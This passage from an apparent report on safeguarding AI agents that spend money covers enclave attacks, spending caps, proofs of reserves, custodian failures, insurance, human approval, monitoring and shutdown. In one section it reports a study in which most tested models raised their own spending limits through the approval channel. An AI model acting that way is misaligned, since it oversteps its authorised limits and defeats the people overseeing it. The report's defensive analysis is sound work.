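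| BadFuse | May 2026 | Full control of the server and its firmware | Forged attestations on an older AMD processor |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Control of the server's software and brief physical access | Made the processor use old data; forged attestations on Intel machines |
| Skyfall | November 2026 | Control of the software that runs virtual machines | Read protected data |
| Mior | November 2026 | The same, plus the server's startup firmware | Read and changed protected data; forged attestations |

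The hardware for the physical attacks is cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) put it at $50 to $1,000 for the first two, and The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) put it at under $200 for DDRop. KU Leuven (2025), whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, said that data center maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide access to a server, and warned that the attack leaves no trace.

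Chip makers and their critics disagree about whether these attacks count as failures. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix for TEE.fail because its enclaves do not promise protection against physical attacks. Schneier replied in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that enclaves are supposed to guard against exactly this danger. Schneier's view is more useful to an agent's principal, who needs protection from the server's operator too.

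Attacks that need only software may be more dangerous in practice, since someone who breaks into a cloud company's systems could run them remotely. Updates can often stop these attacks. AMD released fixes for StackWarp, and The Hacker News reported that AMD would give server makers firmware against Skyfall in November and Mior in December. Until a server's operator installs the relevant update, its enclaves may be vulnerable.

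A principal would normally use an attestation to check that the operator has installed an update. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that an attacker could forge one for any firmware version on the older AMD processor. *Mior* (2026) demonstrated another way to forge attestations. With a forged attestation, a dishonest operator could persuade a principal to send money to a key that the operator already has.

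All of these were research demonstrations, and there is no well-documented case of someone stealing an agent's money this way. A wallet with a few hundred dollars is an unlikely target for an attack that requires this much access, but a server that signs for thousands of agents would be worth much more effort.

### Which known losses would limits have prevented?

The best-documented losses suggest that limits work well against large, unusual payments, provided that nobody else can change the rules.

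| Loss | What would probably have helped | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift | A cap on the dollar value of any token sent | A list of recipients, because the agent's habit was to pay strangers; a cap on USDC alone |
| Payment from Grok's wallet | A cap or recipient list that outsiders could not change | Permissions that widened when someone sent the wallet a token |
| Theft through aixbt's control panel | A cap in a smart account | A cap that the same control panel could raise |
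| Duplicate payments in tests | Refusing a second payment for the same order | Caps, recipient lists and temporary keys |
| Theft from Binance | Rules enforced by Binance's own signing service | Any limit on the customer's agent |

A daily cap of $1,000 would have limited the $106,200 aixbt loss to at most $1,000 a day. The same cap would not have prevented the duplicate payments that Chen and colleagues observed, most of which were for tiny amounts to sellers the agent had reason to pay. Limits also don't protect against a custodian going bankrupt or a stablecoin losing its value.

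These cases can't show how well limits work overall. Reporters cover large losses but not wallets that refuse fraudulent payments, so the record probably leaves out successes, and it may also leave out losses that stayed under a cap. Mao and colleagues identified 12 ways in which a failure in one part of an agent system can cause harm in another, but considered several of them more speculative because few studies had demonstrated them directly.

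A better test would give similar agents the same tasks with and without limits, then count the bad payments the wallet stopped and the good ones it blocked. The second count matters because most payments are good. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, five of them bad, and its wallet stops four of the five along with 1% of the good ones. It would block about 100 good payments, or 25 for every bad one it stopped. That could be acceptable if it prevented a $100,000 theft, but it would be far too many if each bad payment cost a few cents.

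Circle, Coinbase and MetaMask could measure this from their own records but do not appear to have published any results. MetaMask could also count the owners who choose Beast Mode, which it offers to people who want fewer interruptions, and compare their losses with those of owners who keep the limits on.

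## Checking custodians and spreading assets among them

Spending limits can't stop a custodian from going bankrupt, so a principal also has to choose custodians carefully and decide how much to leave with each. The best-known check is proof of reserves, in which an exchange tries to show that it has enough coins to cover its customers' balances. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree* (Chu, La Duca and Gomes) quotes a definition by Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, under which the exchange must prove how much it owes its customers and then prove that it controls the private keys to that many coins.

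Some exchanges have shown that they hold assets without showing how much they owe. In June 2011, after a break-in, Mark Karpelès moved about 424,000 bitcoin in one transaction to show that Mt. Gox still had them. The transaction did not show customers how much Mt. Gox owed, and two years later the coins were gone.

### A proof with three customers

Suppose an exchange owes 5 ether to Ana, 3 to Ben and 2 to Cara. It can prove the total with hashes, short fingerprints of data that change completely if anyone alters the data. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, describe the original method, by Maxwell and Todd, which works roughly like this:

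1. The exchange makes an entry for each customer, with the balance and a hash of the customer's details.
2. It combines Ana's and Ben's entries into a new one with a balance of 8 and a hash calculated from both.
3. It combines that entry with Cara's. The result, the root of the tree, has a balance of 10, and the exchange publishes it.
4. It sends each customer the entries needed to repeat the calculation. Ana gets Ben's and Cara's entries without their names, adds 5 + 3 + 2, recalculates the hashes and compares her result with the published root.
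5. It signs a message with the keys to addresses that hold at least 10 ether. Anyone can look up those balances on the blockchain.

If the exchange has only 7 ether, it could leave Ben out and publish a total of 7. Ana's and Cara's checks would still pass, but Ben could not trace his balance to the root. The method therefore depends on customers checking their own balances. Even with a million customers, each needs only about 20 entries to do this, but *LPOR* (2026), which proposes a simpler kind of proof, calls the process cumbersome for ordinary users.

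An AI agent could check every proof, even though the work is repetitive. It should take the root from a public place such as a blockchain, because a dishonest exchange could send different customers different roots.

Earlier research suggested that as few as 0.05% of customers need to check their balances. If that share of customers checks at random and the exchange has shrunk 10,000 balances, the chance that at least one victim notices is 99.3%. If the exchange has instead removed a single very large balance, the chance is 0.05%.

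### How an insolvent exchange can pass

The exchange with 7 ether could borrow 3 more for the day of the proof. Mohamed and Karame note that exchanges have typically published proofs at long intervals, such as monthly, which makes this easy. Borrowing $1 billion of coins for one day at 10% a year would cost about $274,000.

A custodian could have debts other than customer balances. If it holds 10 ether and owes 10 to customers and 4 to a lender, it passes a check that compares its assets only with customer balances. In a bankruptcy that pooled all the claims, customers would recover about 71%.

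The exchange could also make a deal with Ben. It records his balance as zero, he agrees not to check, and in return he gets to withdraw before everyone else. Mohamed and Karame point out that Ben risks almost nothing, because if he changes his mind he can run the check and complain that the exchange cheated him.

A cruder trick, also covered in an explanation on ChainCatcher, uses a negative balance. The exchange invents a customer with −3 ether and pairs that entry with Ana's 5, giving 2. Ben and Cara together have 5, so the root shows 7 instead of 10. Only Ana receives the −3 entry, so Ben and Cara see nothing odd. The same explanation shows how the trees leak private information, since a customer can learn that a stranger has 164 ether.

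### What zero-knowledge proofs add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. An exchange can use one to show that no balance is negative and that the balances add up to the total it claims. Deng and Clark explain that the proof can also hide the number of customers, the total and the exchange's addresses. They think such proofs are worth improving because they are a real obstacle to fraud and incompetence.

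The cryptography guarantees the arithmetic but not the list of customers. It can't reveal a borrowed coin, an unrecorded debt or Ben's private deal.

After the October theft, Binance (2026) took a snapshot of its reserves at midnight UTC on October 31 and said that calculating the full proof would take 40 to 50 hours. NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026) reported that the proof was ready on November 2. By then Binance had replaced about 90% of what the thieves took. It said its ten main tokens, including bitcoin, ether and USDC, were fully backed, but the missing 10% was in less common tokens, so the announcement gave little comfort to anyone who held those. A proof measures what an exchange has, not how well the exchange guards it, so one published the day before the theft could have been accurate.

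Mohamed and Karame propose that customers sign every change to their balances. The exchange could then record Ben's balance as zero only if he had signed a withdrawal, which would leave him no grounds for complaint. Signing every change would annoy a person, but an agent could do it automatically. Speed is a bigger obstacle. Their prototype handled 369 updates a second with about 65,000 customers. They estimate that a large exchange may process a million in three minutes, or roughly 5,600 a second.

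### Audits, capital and licenses

An audit of a custodian should cover its debts and internal controls as well as its coins. *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), a staff advisory from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American listed companies, warns that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and provide no "meaningful assurance". In one common type, the exchange's managers choose what the outside firm checks. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has also told investors not to treat such reports as a substitute for an audit.

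Principals often have no audit of their custodian to read. The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Warns Investors About Proof-of-Reserve Reports from Crypto Companies* notes that privately held companies don't need a full audit, and that the audit firm Mazars paused its work for all cryptocurrency clients within weeks of Binance hiring it. Coinbase has to publish audited accounts because it is a listed company.

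Audits also fail. Prager Metis, one of FTX's auditors, later paid to settle SEC charges over its work for the exchange. The SEC alleged that the firm had not understood the risk in FTX's ties to its founder's trading company.

Capital rules make a custodian keep some of its own money to absorb losses, but the minimums can be small. The EU's MiCA starts at €125,000 for a company that only keeps coins for others. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has proposed a minimum of $5 million for new stablecoin issuers it supervises, which it could adjust for each issuer, according to Seivold's (2026) staff memo, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on GENIUS Act Requirements and Standards*. An issuer with $1 billion of tokens and only $5 million of capital could lose 0.5% of its reserves before holders were short. The proposal would let an issuer keep up to 40% of its reserves at one institution,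 so a single bank failure could still cause a far larger loss.

A license lets a regulator inspect a custodian and close it. *OCC Finalizes Rule to Implement GENIUS Act on Payment Stablecoins* (2026) reports that the OCC, the main supervisor of American national banks, completed its stablecoin rule in October 2026, covering issuers and some custody. Exchanges that hold bitcoin and ether still have no comparable federal regime. *CLARITY Act Stalls, But SEC Gives Crypto a Boost* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports that the Senate failed to advance the CLARITY Act, which was meant to settle wider market rules.

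The record of failed firms suggests that no single check is enough.

| Firm | What would probably have exposed the problem | What missed it, or would have |
|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox | Fresh signatures from its addresses in 2013 | The balances on its website |
| QuadrigaCX | Signatures from its addresses | Account balances, some of which its chief executive had invented |
| FTX | A complete proof of reserves, unless it borrowed the missing coins | Audits |
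| Celsius | Reading the terms, which gave it ownership of Earn deposits | Proof that it controlled the coins |
| Prime Trust | A signature from its old wallet, which it could not have produced | Its Nevada license; a list of addresses and balances |
| Synapse | Comparing its ledger with the banks' balances | Deposit insurance at those banks |
| Lehman's London broker | Reading the contract's terms on reuse of collateral | Audited accounts |
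| Binance | Possibly a security review of its signing systems | Proof of reserves |

Reading the terms takes a principal very little effort, and an agent could flag any clause that transfers ownership of the assets. Most other useful checks need the custodian's cooperation. A principal can ask for them before depositing and treat a refusal as a reason to choose another custodian.

### What insurance covers

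| Cover | When it pays | Limit | Digital assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US deposit insurance (FDIC) | An insured bank fails | $250,000 per depositor, per bank, in each ownership category | None |
| US broker insurance (SIPC) | A member broker fails and customers' assets are missing | $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash | Only tokens that qualify as securities under SIPC's law |
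| Private cover above SIPC | SIPC's limits run out | Set by the policy and shared among customers | Usually none |
| A custodian's crime policy | Thieves take assets that the policy covers | Set by the policy and shared among customers | Often yes |

The FDIC (2022) states that nobody has lost insured money in a bank failure since 1934. But deposit insurance excludes theft and fraud, and it doesn't pay when an exchange, custodian or wallet provider fails. Before Voyager failed in 2022, it had told customers that the FDIC insured their deposits. Stevens (2022) explains in *Crypto customers need FDIC protection* that the insurance applied only to dollars at Voyager's bank, which had not failed.

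The FDIC's April 2026 proposal would not insure stablecoin holders individually. It would count a bank deposit in a stablecoin's reserves as the issuer's, so all the holders together would have $250,000 of insurance at that bank. The proposal would treat a tokenized deposit, which is an ordinary bank deposit that the bank records on a blockchain, like any other deposit. An agent that used tokenized deposits could have insured dollars, though fewer sellers might accept them. It is still unclear who pays when a stablecoin issuer fails. Radar Digital's *FDIC points to gap in US stablecoin law* reports that the FDIC wants Congress to clarify this for issuing banks without deposit insurance, because it does not want its own fund to pay.

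*Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?* (Wack, 2026) reports that a group of community banks plans to sell insurance for deposits above $250,000, and that skeptics point to the spotty history of such schemes. In 1985, for example, one Ohio savings bank collapsed and wiped out the private fund that insured it and about 70 others.

SIPC protects stocks, bonds and money market funds at a broker, but not bitcoin or ether. It also excludes most futures and the cash held for trading them, so it would not help a customer whose agent trades futures at Coinbase. Stone (2026), in *Schwab Opens Bitcoin and Ether Trading to All Eligible Clients*, notes that even Schwab, a well-known broker, states on its website that neither SIPC nor the FDIC covers the coins it sells.

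Some brokers buy insurance for losses above SIPC's limits. tastytrade's *Securities Accounts (Apex)* describes a policy that pays each customer up to $37.5 million for securities and $900,000 for cash, with a combined limit of $150 million for all customers. If eligible losses came to $600 million, the policy could cover at most a quarter of them.

Private crime policies are the main source of cover for stolen coins. Coinbase announced in 2019 that it had $255 million of cover for its hot wallets, which would have paid about 4% of Binance's loss. These policies usually pay the custodian rather than its customers, and they exclude bankruptcies not caused by theft. Coinbase has also told customers that its policy doesn't cover unauthorized access to their individual accounts, so it would probably not help a principal whose agent was tricked. Before relying on a policy, a principal should ask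 for its current limit, which wallets it covers and what it excludes.

### Splitting money among four custodians

Suppose a principal has $100,000, each custodian has a 2% chance of failing in a year, and the principal loses everything held at a custodian that fails. With one custodian, the expected loss is $2,000 (2% × $100,000). With $25,000 at each of four custodians, it is still $2,000 (4 × 2% × $25,000).

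If an agent splits its assets among four custodians, each with an independent 2% chance of failing and losing what it holds, the agent's chance of losing something rises from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. Its chance of losing everything falls from 2% to 0.02⁴, or about one in six million.

| Custodians that fail | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.24% | $0 |
| One | 7.53% | $25,000 |
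| Two | 0.23% | $50,000 |
| Three | 0.003% | $75,000 |
| Four | 0.000016% | $100,000 |

Splitting $100,000 evenly among four custodians makes sense for a principal who could survive losing $25,000 but not the full amount. It also helps when customers eventually get their money back, because the agent can keep paying its bills from the other three accounts during a freeze that might last years.

The expected loss stays the same only if the custodians are equally safe. If the fourth custodian has a 10% chance of failing, the expected loss doubles to $4,000. Insurance can make splitting better than the example suggests. If a company with $1 million in cash at one bank spreads it evenly among four separate banks, the uninsured share falls from three-quarters to zero.

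More accounts also mean more passwords, more terms to read and more claims to file. A principal with $400 is probably better off with one good custodian.

### When custodians fail together

If a shared event has a 0.5% chance each year of making all four custodians fail, and each custodian's total risk is still 2%, the expected loss remains $2,000. The chance of losing something falls to about 6.4%, but the chance of losing everything rises to 0.5%, about 31,000 times as high as in the table.

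Custodians might fail together because they share a supplier. Schwab's bank holds its clients' coins but uses another company, Paxos, for sub-custody and trading. A principal who also had an account with a second broker that used Paxos would have much the same exposure through both accounts. Several exchanges might also use the same wallet software or cloud provider. USDC spread across several exchanges still depends on its issuer, Circle, so a principal worried about issuers also has to hold tokens from different issuers.

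If the agent can withdraw from all four accounts, someone who takes control of it can empty them all, so splitting the assets doesn't reduce that risk. Separate credentials help only if no single agent has all of them.

A panic can make custodians fail together even if they share no suppliers. Celsius, Voyager, FTX and Genesis all went bankrupt between July 2022 and January 2023, as falling prices and bad loans at one company set off withdrawals at others. These four failures can't be fairly compared directly with the one-in-six-million figure, because they were picked in hindsight from a large industry. Still, the independence assumption is clearly poor for cryptocurrency companies that lend to each other. A principal would get more protection from mixing types of custodian, for example an insured bank, an exchange that doesn't lend out customers' coins, and a wallet with its own key.

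### Moving money on a warning

Besides slow or refused withdrawals, the warning signs include a late proof of reserves, an auditor's departure and prices out of line with other exchanges. Bitcoin cost noticeably more on Mt. Gox than elsewhere for much of 2013 because customers who could not withdraw dollars were buying coins to withdraw instead. An agent could watch for these signs and make small test withdrawals, though a dishonest custodian can keep paying small withdrawals for a long time.

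Most of an agent's alarms about custodians will be false, because failures are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 custodians fail in a year, and the agent's alarm sounds before 16 of those failures but also for 98 of the 980 custodians that survive. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are real.

It can still make sense to act on all 114 alarms. If the agent has $25,000 at each custodian and a failure would cost half of that, leaving the 16 that fail in time saves 16 × $12,500, or $200,000. That is about $1,750 per alarm, far more than an ordinary withdrawal costs. The calculation changes if leaving means selling at a bad price, as it did for people who sold USDC for 88 cents during the panic of March 2023.

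Many agents acting on the same false alarm could also start a run, as in the earlier example of a solvent broker. A criminal might plant a false warning to steal the money as it moves, so the wallet should allow emergency withdrawals only to accounts the principal has already approved.

Agents could avoid some of this by acting in stages. An agent could respond to a weak sign of trouble by stopping deposits and new commitments. It would take everything out only if it had stronger evidence, such as a withdrawal that fails without a technical explanation.

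### When a court wants the money back

To recover a withdrawal under the 90-day rule in US bankruptcy law, the trustee must generally show that the custodian was insolvent, that it was paying an existing debt, and that the payment gave the customer more than a liquidation would have. The law presumes insolvency during those 90 days, and the trustee usually has two years to sue.

Suppose an agent withdraws $25,000 one month before the custodian's bankruptcy filing, and other customers recover 40% of their claims. If the principal has to return the money, they get a $25,000 claim in exchange and eventually receive $10,000. Apart from legal costs, the principal is no worse off than if the agent had left the money there.

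Withdrawing coins can cause a loss that staying would not, because a court may order the customer to return the coins themselves. Suppose the agent withdrew ten ether and sold them at $1,500 each. If the price is $3,000 when the principal has to return them, replacing them costs $15,000 more than the sale raised.

Customers have several defenses when a trustee tries to recover their withdrawals. The rule covers only the custodian's property, so a customer who owned segregated coins has a good argument for keeping them. The trustee of a bankrupt business also can't use the rule to recover transfers totaling less than $8,575 from one creditor, which would protect many small agents. Another exception protects some payments on financial contracts, but how far it covers withdrawals from cryptocurrency companies is disputed. A settlement in the Celsius bankruptcy plan generally spared customers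 who had withdrawn $100,000 or less in the 90 days before bankruptcy, and Celsius's estate sued many who had withdrawn more.

The law also protects payments made in the ordinary course of business. An agent that moves everything above a fixed working balance to a bank each night is more likely to qualify for this defense than one that empties its account after a rumor, though no court has yet decided such a case involving an AI agent. The nightly transfer also leaves less money at the exchange if it fails, even if there was no warning.

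## Human approval, monitoring and the power to stop an agent

Spending limits and careful choice of custodians reduce what an agent can lose, but someone may still need to intervene while it is working. A person can approve payments in advance, watch what the agent does, or stop it and freeze its assets. Each of these tasks requires different information and leaves the person a different amount of time to act.

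| Job | What the person must see | How fast they must act | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a payment | The recipient, the full amount and any lasting permission the signature gives | Before the offer expires; the agent can usually wait | A false or crowded screen; too many requests; an agent that can approve its own request |
| Watching activity | The money going out, next to the work the agent had to do | Sometimes within seconds | Alerts that nobody reads; figures that come from the agent itself |
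| Stopping the agent or freezing its assets | Every open order, loan, position and permission | Within minutes during a theft; over hours or days otherwise | Having no procedure; commitments that continue without the agent |

### Why people approve the wrong thing

On May 2, 2022, a trader at the London securities business of Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the field for the number of units, which created an order for $444 billion. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the British financial regulator's account of the case, a pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the software let traders override. A second window showed the order's remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

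A Citigroup trader approved an order even though the second window described it accurately. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order 14 minutes later, and it lost $48 million. Bybit staff, by contrast, approved a transfer that their screen described falsely.

Blocks that the trader could not override worked much better. Two of them stopped $248 billion of the order before the second window appeared. According to the Bank of England's notice on the case, 65 of the 711 messages were such blocks. The Bank criticized Citigroup for showing them in the same list as warnings that a trader could dismiss. Citigroup's New York desk had a firm limit on the total size of such orders from 2013, but the London desk had none.

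Adding a second approver doesn't always help. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that a payments employee and a second official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee noticed it 90 minutes after the payment posted, and the bank reversed it several hours later. Two people who each miss one error in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if they check independently, but about one in ten if the second trusts the first.

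People also tire of being asked to approve things. Allen and colleagues attribute the long failure of very small online payments to the effort of deciding whether each item was worth a few cents. Cryptocurrency made such payments cheaper, but people still didn't want to make the decisions. Attackers can exploit this fatigue. In 2022 someone with a stolen password repeatedly tried to log in to an Uber contractor's account. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, and the contractor eventually accepted one.

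Approving every payment for an agent that makes 1,000 a day would take a person more than five and a half hours, even at 20 seconds each. A principal can reduce this time by approving only large payments, payments to new recipients and requests for lasting permissions. The approval screen should show anything unusual first, and give the recipient's name and the value in dollars as well as the address and the number of tokens.

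Card companies expect approvals to become less common. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that people would at first have to approve most agent purchases through a notification, and suggested that trust would grow with repetition. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, likewise says OpenAI aims to give agents more control over time. A long record of good purchases is a reason to relax the checks on similar purchases. But people who approve a thousand routine orders also learn to stop reading the requests, so they are less likely to notice the first strange one.

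### A device the agent can't use

Human approval offers little protection if the agent can approve its own requests. In October, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that most of the models they tested raised their own spending limit at least once when the models had access to the approval channel. The researchers argue that approval should come through a trusted device that the agent can neither use nor imitate.

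Their prototype, Countersign, uses a phone, and an approval works roughly as follows:

1. The payment service receives a request from the agent and sends its contents to the owner's phone.
2. The phone displays the request.
3. The owner approves it with a button or a fingerprint.
4. The phone signs that exact request with a key stored in its hardware.
5. The service checks the signature before it acts.

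A separate device is necessary, but Breckenridge and colleagues prove that the device must also be able to show the service that it generated the signing key itself. Otherwise the service can't distinguish the owner's key from one that the agent created. By their analysis, common authenticator apps and hardware wallets don't meet the requirements.

The design also covers owners who want the agent to approve its own requests, whether to save time or to blame it later. Requiring a physical action on the phone makes self-approval harder, and makes an owner's claim that the agent acted alone less believable. The design doesn't address whether the owner reads the request, so Citigroup's trader could still have approved the $196 billion order on a perfectly secure phone.

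### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Monitoring an agent is useful only if someone can act before much more money leaves. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a software malfunction on August 1, 2012 at Knight Capital, an American broker that then accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares.

In the preceding days, a technician had installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once activated that code. A later change had also stopped the old code from detecting when it had completed an order, so once the market opened, the server kept trading for orders it had already filled.

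While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. It lost over $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the fault continued.

Starting about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff didn't usually read messages of that type. After the opening, senior employees saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no automatic alert and had no means of stopping orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

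Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running the old code too.

Citigroup's monitoring also failed in 2022. Because of staff leave, a desk that normally watched clients' orders had taken over responsibility for the bank's own orders eight minutes before the mistake. It didn't pass on any of the 284 alerts the order generated. Another team's software filtered out all but eight of them. That team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader canceled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

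The SEC noted that Knight didn't compare the orders leaving its system with those entering it. That check could have caught the fault, since 212 orders went in and several million came out. An agent's principal can make a similar comparison. If an agent has three invoices to pay, a fourth payment should raise an alert. The payment records should come from the custodian or the blockchain, because the agent's own report may repeat its mistake. Alqithami similarly recommends checking balances after a transaction instead of relying on the receipt alone.

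When Binance received an alert, it had lost less than 10% of what it would eventually lose, but its staff then had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access. Knight and Binance both noticed the problem early enough to prevent most of the loss, but neither had a tested way to stop it.

People are often too slow to stop a faulty agent, even with a good procedure. Suppose the agent pays out $20 a second, and a person needs five minutes to see the alert, five to understand it and five to stop the agent. The loss is $18,000. An automatic rule that suspends the agent once it has spent $600 within a minute would stop it after 30 seconds.

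Allen and colleagues call such rules circuit breakers, after the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices move sharply. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes them for whole markets of agents. The system would first slow down particular agents or raise their transaction costs. In serious cases it would pause all nonessential activity until an investigation had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. A circuit breaker also blocks legitimate payments, and a competitor who learned what triggers it could set it off deliberately to shut an agent down.

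### Trading limits that only the broker can change

The SEC had adopted a rule in November 2010 to prevent accidents like Knight's. Under the market-access rule, a broker that connects customers to an exchange must check orders before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset financial limits or appear mistaken or duplicated. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires these controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions.

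According to SEC staff in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), only the broker may adjust a customer's credit limit during the day. The broker can use another company's software if that company is independent of the customer. If carrying out an order involves any electronic system, the checks must be automatic, so a person watching a screen isn't enough.

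The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when its software failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive had signed the annual certificate that the rule requires. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013).

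FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the industry body that oversees American brokers, criticizes firms that set unreasonable limits or fail to reverse temporary increases. A principal who raises an agent's cap for one purchase could avoid the second mistake by setting the cap to return to its old value automatically. The guidance also recommends that employees record why they released an order that triggered a warning, and that a supervisor review those reasons.

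The market-access rule offers limited protection to an agent's principal. It covers stocks and other securities, but not futures or ordinary trading in bitcoin or ether. Brokers also set limits partly to protect themselves and the market. A broker might reasonably let a wealthy customer trade $1 million a day, even if that customer wants an agent to risk only $500. The principal therefore still needs a lower limit, and the rule's main idea, that the trader should not be able to change the limit, applies to that one too.

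### What continues after the software stops

When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had a net long position of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Stopping the software prevented new trades but left Knight exposed to price changes in these stocks until it closed the positions.

Agents also leave commitments on exchanges, blockchains and other companies' computers. After a principal switches off an agent:

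- an exchange can still fill orders that the agent placed earlier;
- a futures position can still lose money and need more margin;
- a loan continues to accumulate interest;
- a smart contract with permission to withdraw tokens can still use it;
- anyone who has a signed transaction that hasn't expired can still submit it.

Suppose an agent has deposited ten ether, worth $30,000, with a lending protocol and borrowed 18,000 USDC. The protocol allows outsiders to repay the loan and take collateral once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, which happens if ether falls from $3,000 to below $2,250. A working agent could repay part of the loan before then. If the principal has switched it off, outsiders can repay the whole loan and take ether worth 5% more than the debt, which costs the principal $900.

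Stopping an agent can cause a loss that the agent would have prevented. If the agent is merely performing badly, the principal might first restrict it to actions that reduce its positions. Even those actions are too dangerous to allow if someone else has taken control of the agent, because a thief could sell its assets to an accomplice at a low price and describe the sales as reductions.

### Winding down an agent's positions

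An orderly shutdown has four steps, and the principal needs a separate key or login to carry them out.

1. **Revoke the agent's access.** The principal cancels its temporary keys, exchange permissions and payment credentials, and turns off any program that restarts it. Otherwise the agent could replace orders as fast as the principal cancels them. The owner of a plain blockchain address can't revoke its key, so the only remedy is to move the assets to a new address.
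2. **Cancel what could still commit money.** This includes open orders, scheduled payments, unused purchase mandates and permissions to withdraw tokens. Each cancellation on a blockchain usually costs a network fee, so the wallet needs some of the blockchain's own currency. Orders that limit the loss on an open position should stay until someone closes the position.
3. **Close the positions.** The principal repays loans to release the collateral, and closes both sides of a hedge together so that neither is left exposed. Selling a large holding of a rarely traded token might take days, as a quick sale can push the price down sharply.
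4. **Move the remaining funds to a named person.** The destination should be an account or address that the principal has approved and tested in advance. Naming a particular person, with a deputy, ensures that someone is responsible for taxes, refunds and any later bankruptcy claim.

The order changes during a theft. The principal should freeze the account immediately or, if that isn't possible, move any assets that aren't securing a loan. The principal should then deal with the remaining positions.

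Some exchanges provide a timer that cancels a customer's open orders unless the customer's software checks in regularly. The timer helps if an agent crashes at night, but it doesn't close positions or repay loans. Alqithami's checklist for agents on blockchains also covers jobs that stop halfway, such as when an agent has sold one token but not yet bought the other, leaving the principal with an asset that neither intended to keep.

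A principal can rehearse stopping an agent with a small balance. The agent opens one order, one loan and one withdrawal permission, and the person responsible has to find and close all three without its help. Timing the exercise shows how long the agent could keep spending in an emergency, which helps the principal set more realistic spending caps.

### The power to freeze

A custodian that can freeze an account can stop an agent when the agent's principal is asleep or has lost the login. Companies with this power helped freeze or intercept $2.85 billion of what thieves took from Binance. Citigroup could reverse its $81 trillion mistake because it controlled the records.

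A custodian's power to freeze an agent's money also makes the principal dependent on the custodian. The custodian can freeze an honest agent's money because of a false alarm, a legal demand or its own bankruptcy. Customers of Mt. Gox and Celsius lost access to their money because those companies failed, not because anyone was supervising the customers. A principal who moves to a wallet that nobody else can freeze avoids this risk but loses the help a custodian could give during a theft.

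A smart account can let several people pause payments without letting any of them move money. Suppose five people can each pause an account, and each is reachable 60% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least one is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. If each person has a 1% chance per year of pausing the account wrongly, the chance of a wrongful pause is about 5% per year. The account could end a pause after two days unless a second person renews it, so one mistaken or malicious person could not lock the money up for long.

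This arrangement controls only the account. It can't stop Circle from freezing USDC inside it, and it can't recover money that has already left.

### The case for assets that no intermediary can seize

Some people want money that no company can freeze, for reasons unrelated to AI. Allen and colleagues trace this aim to a movement that values systems open to everyone and distrusts intermediaries. They also describe censorship resistance, which means a blockchain should remain usable even if some of the people running it try to exclude someone.

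In February 2022, the Canadian government used emergency powers to have banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests in Ottawa and elsewhere, without a court order for each account. A federal court ruled in 2024 that the government had acted unreasonably in invoking those powers. In a separate lawsuit, an Ontario court ordered a freeze on some protesters' bitcoin. Nunchuk, a wallet software company that received the order, replied that it couldn't freeze the bitcoin because it had no access to users' keys.

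An agent's principal might want to avoid intermediaries if a bank refuses to serve agents or a custodian is close to bankruptcy. Holding bitcoin or ether under the principal's own key makes this possible. But the lack of an intermediary also protected the thieves who took ether and bitcoin from Binance.

A principal can keep the power to stop an agent even when no intermediary can seize the agent's assets. For example, the principal can hold ether in a smart account and give the agent a temporary, revocable key. Revoking the key stops the agent from spending the ether, even though no company can freeze it. A court can also order an identifiable principal to revoke the key, and can punish a refusal. The more serious danger is an agent that has sole control of its money and no identifiable principal.

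### Agents that nobody can stop

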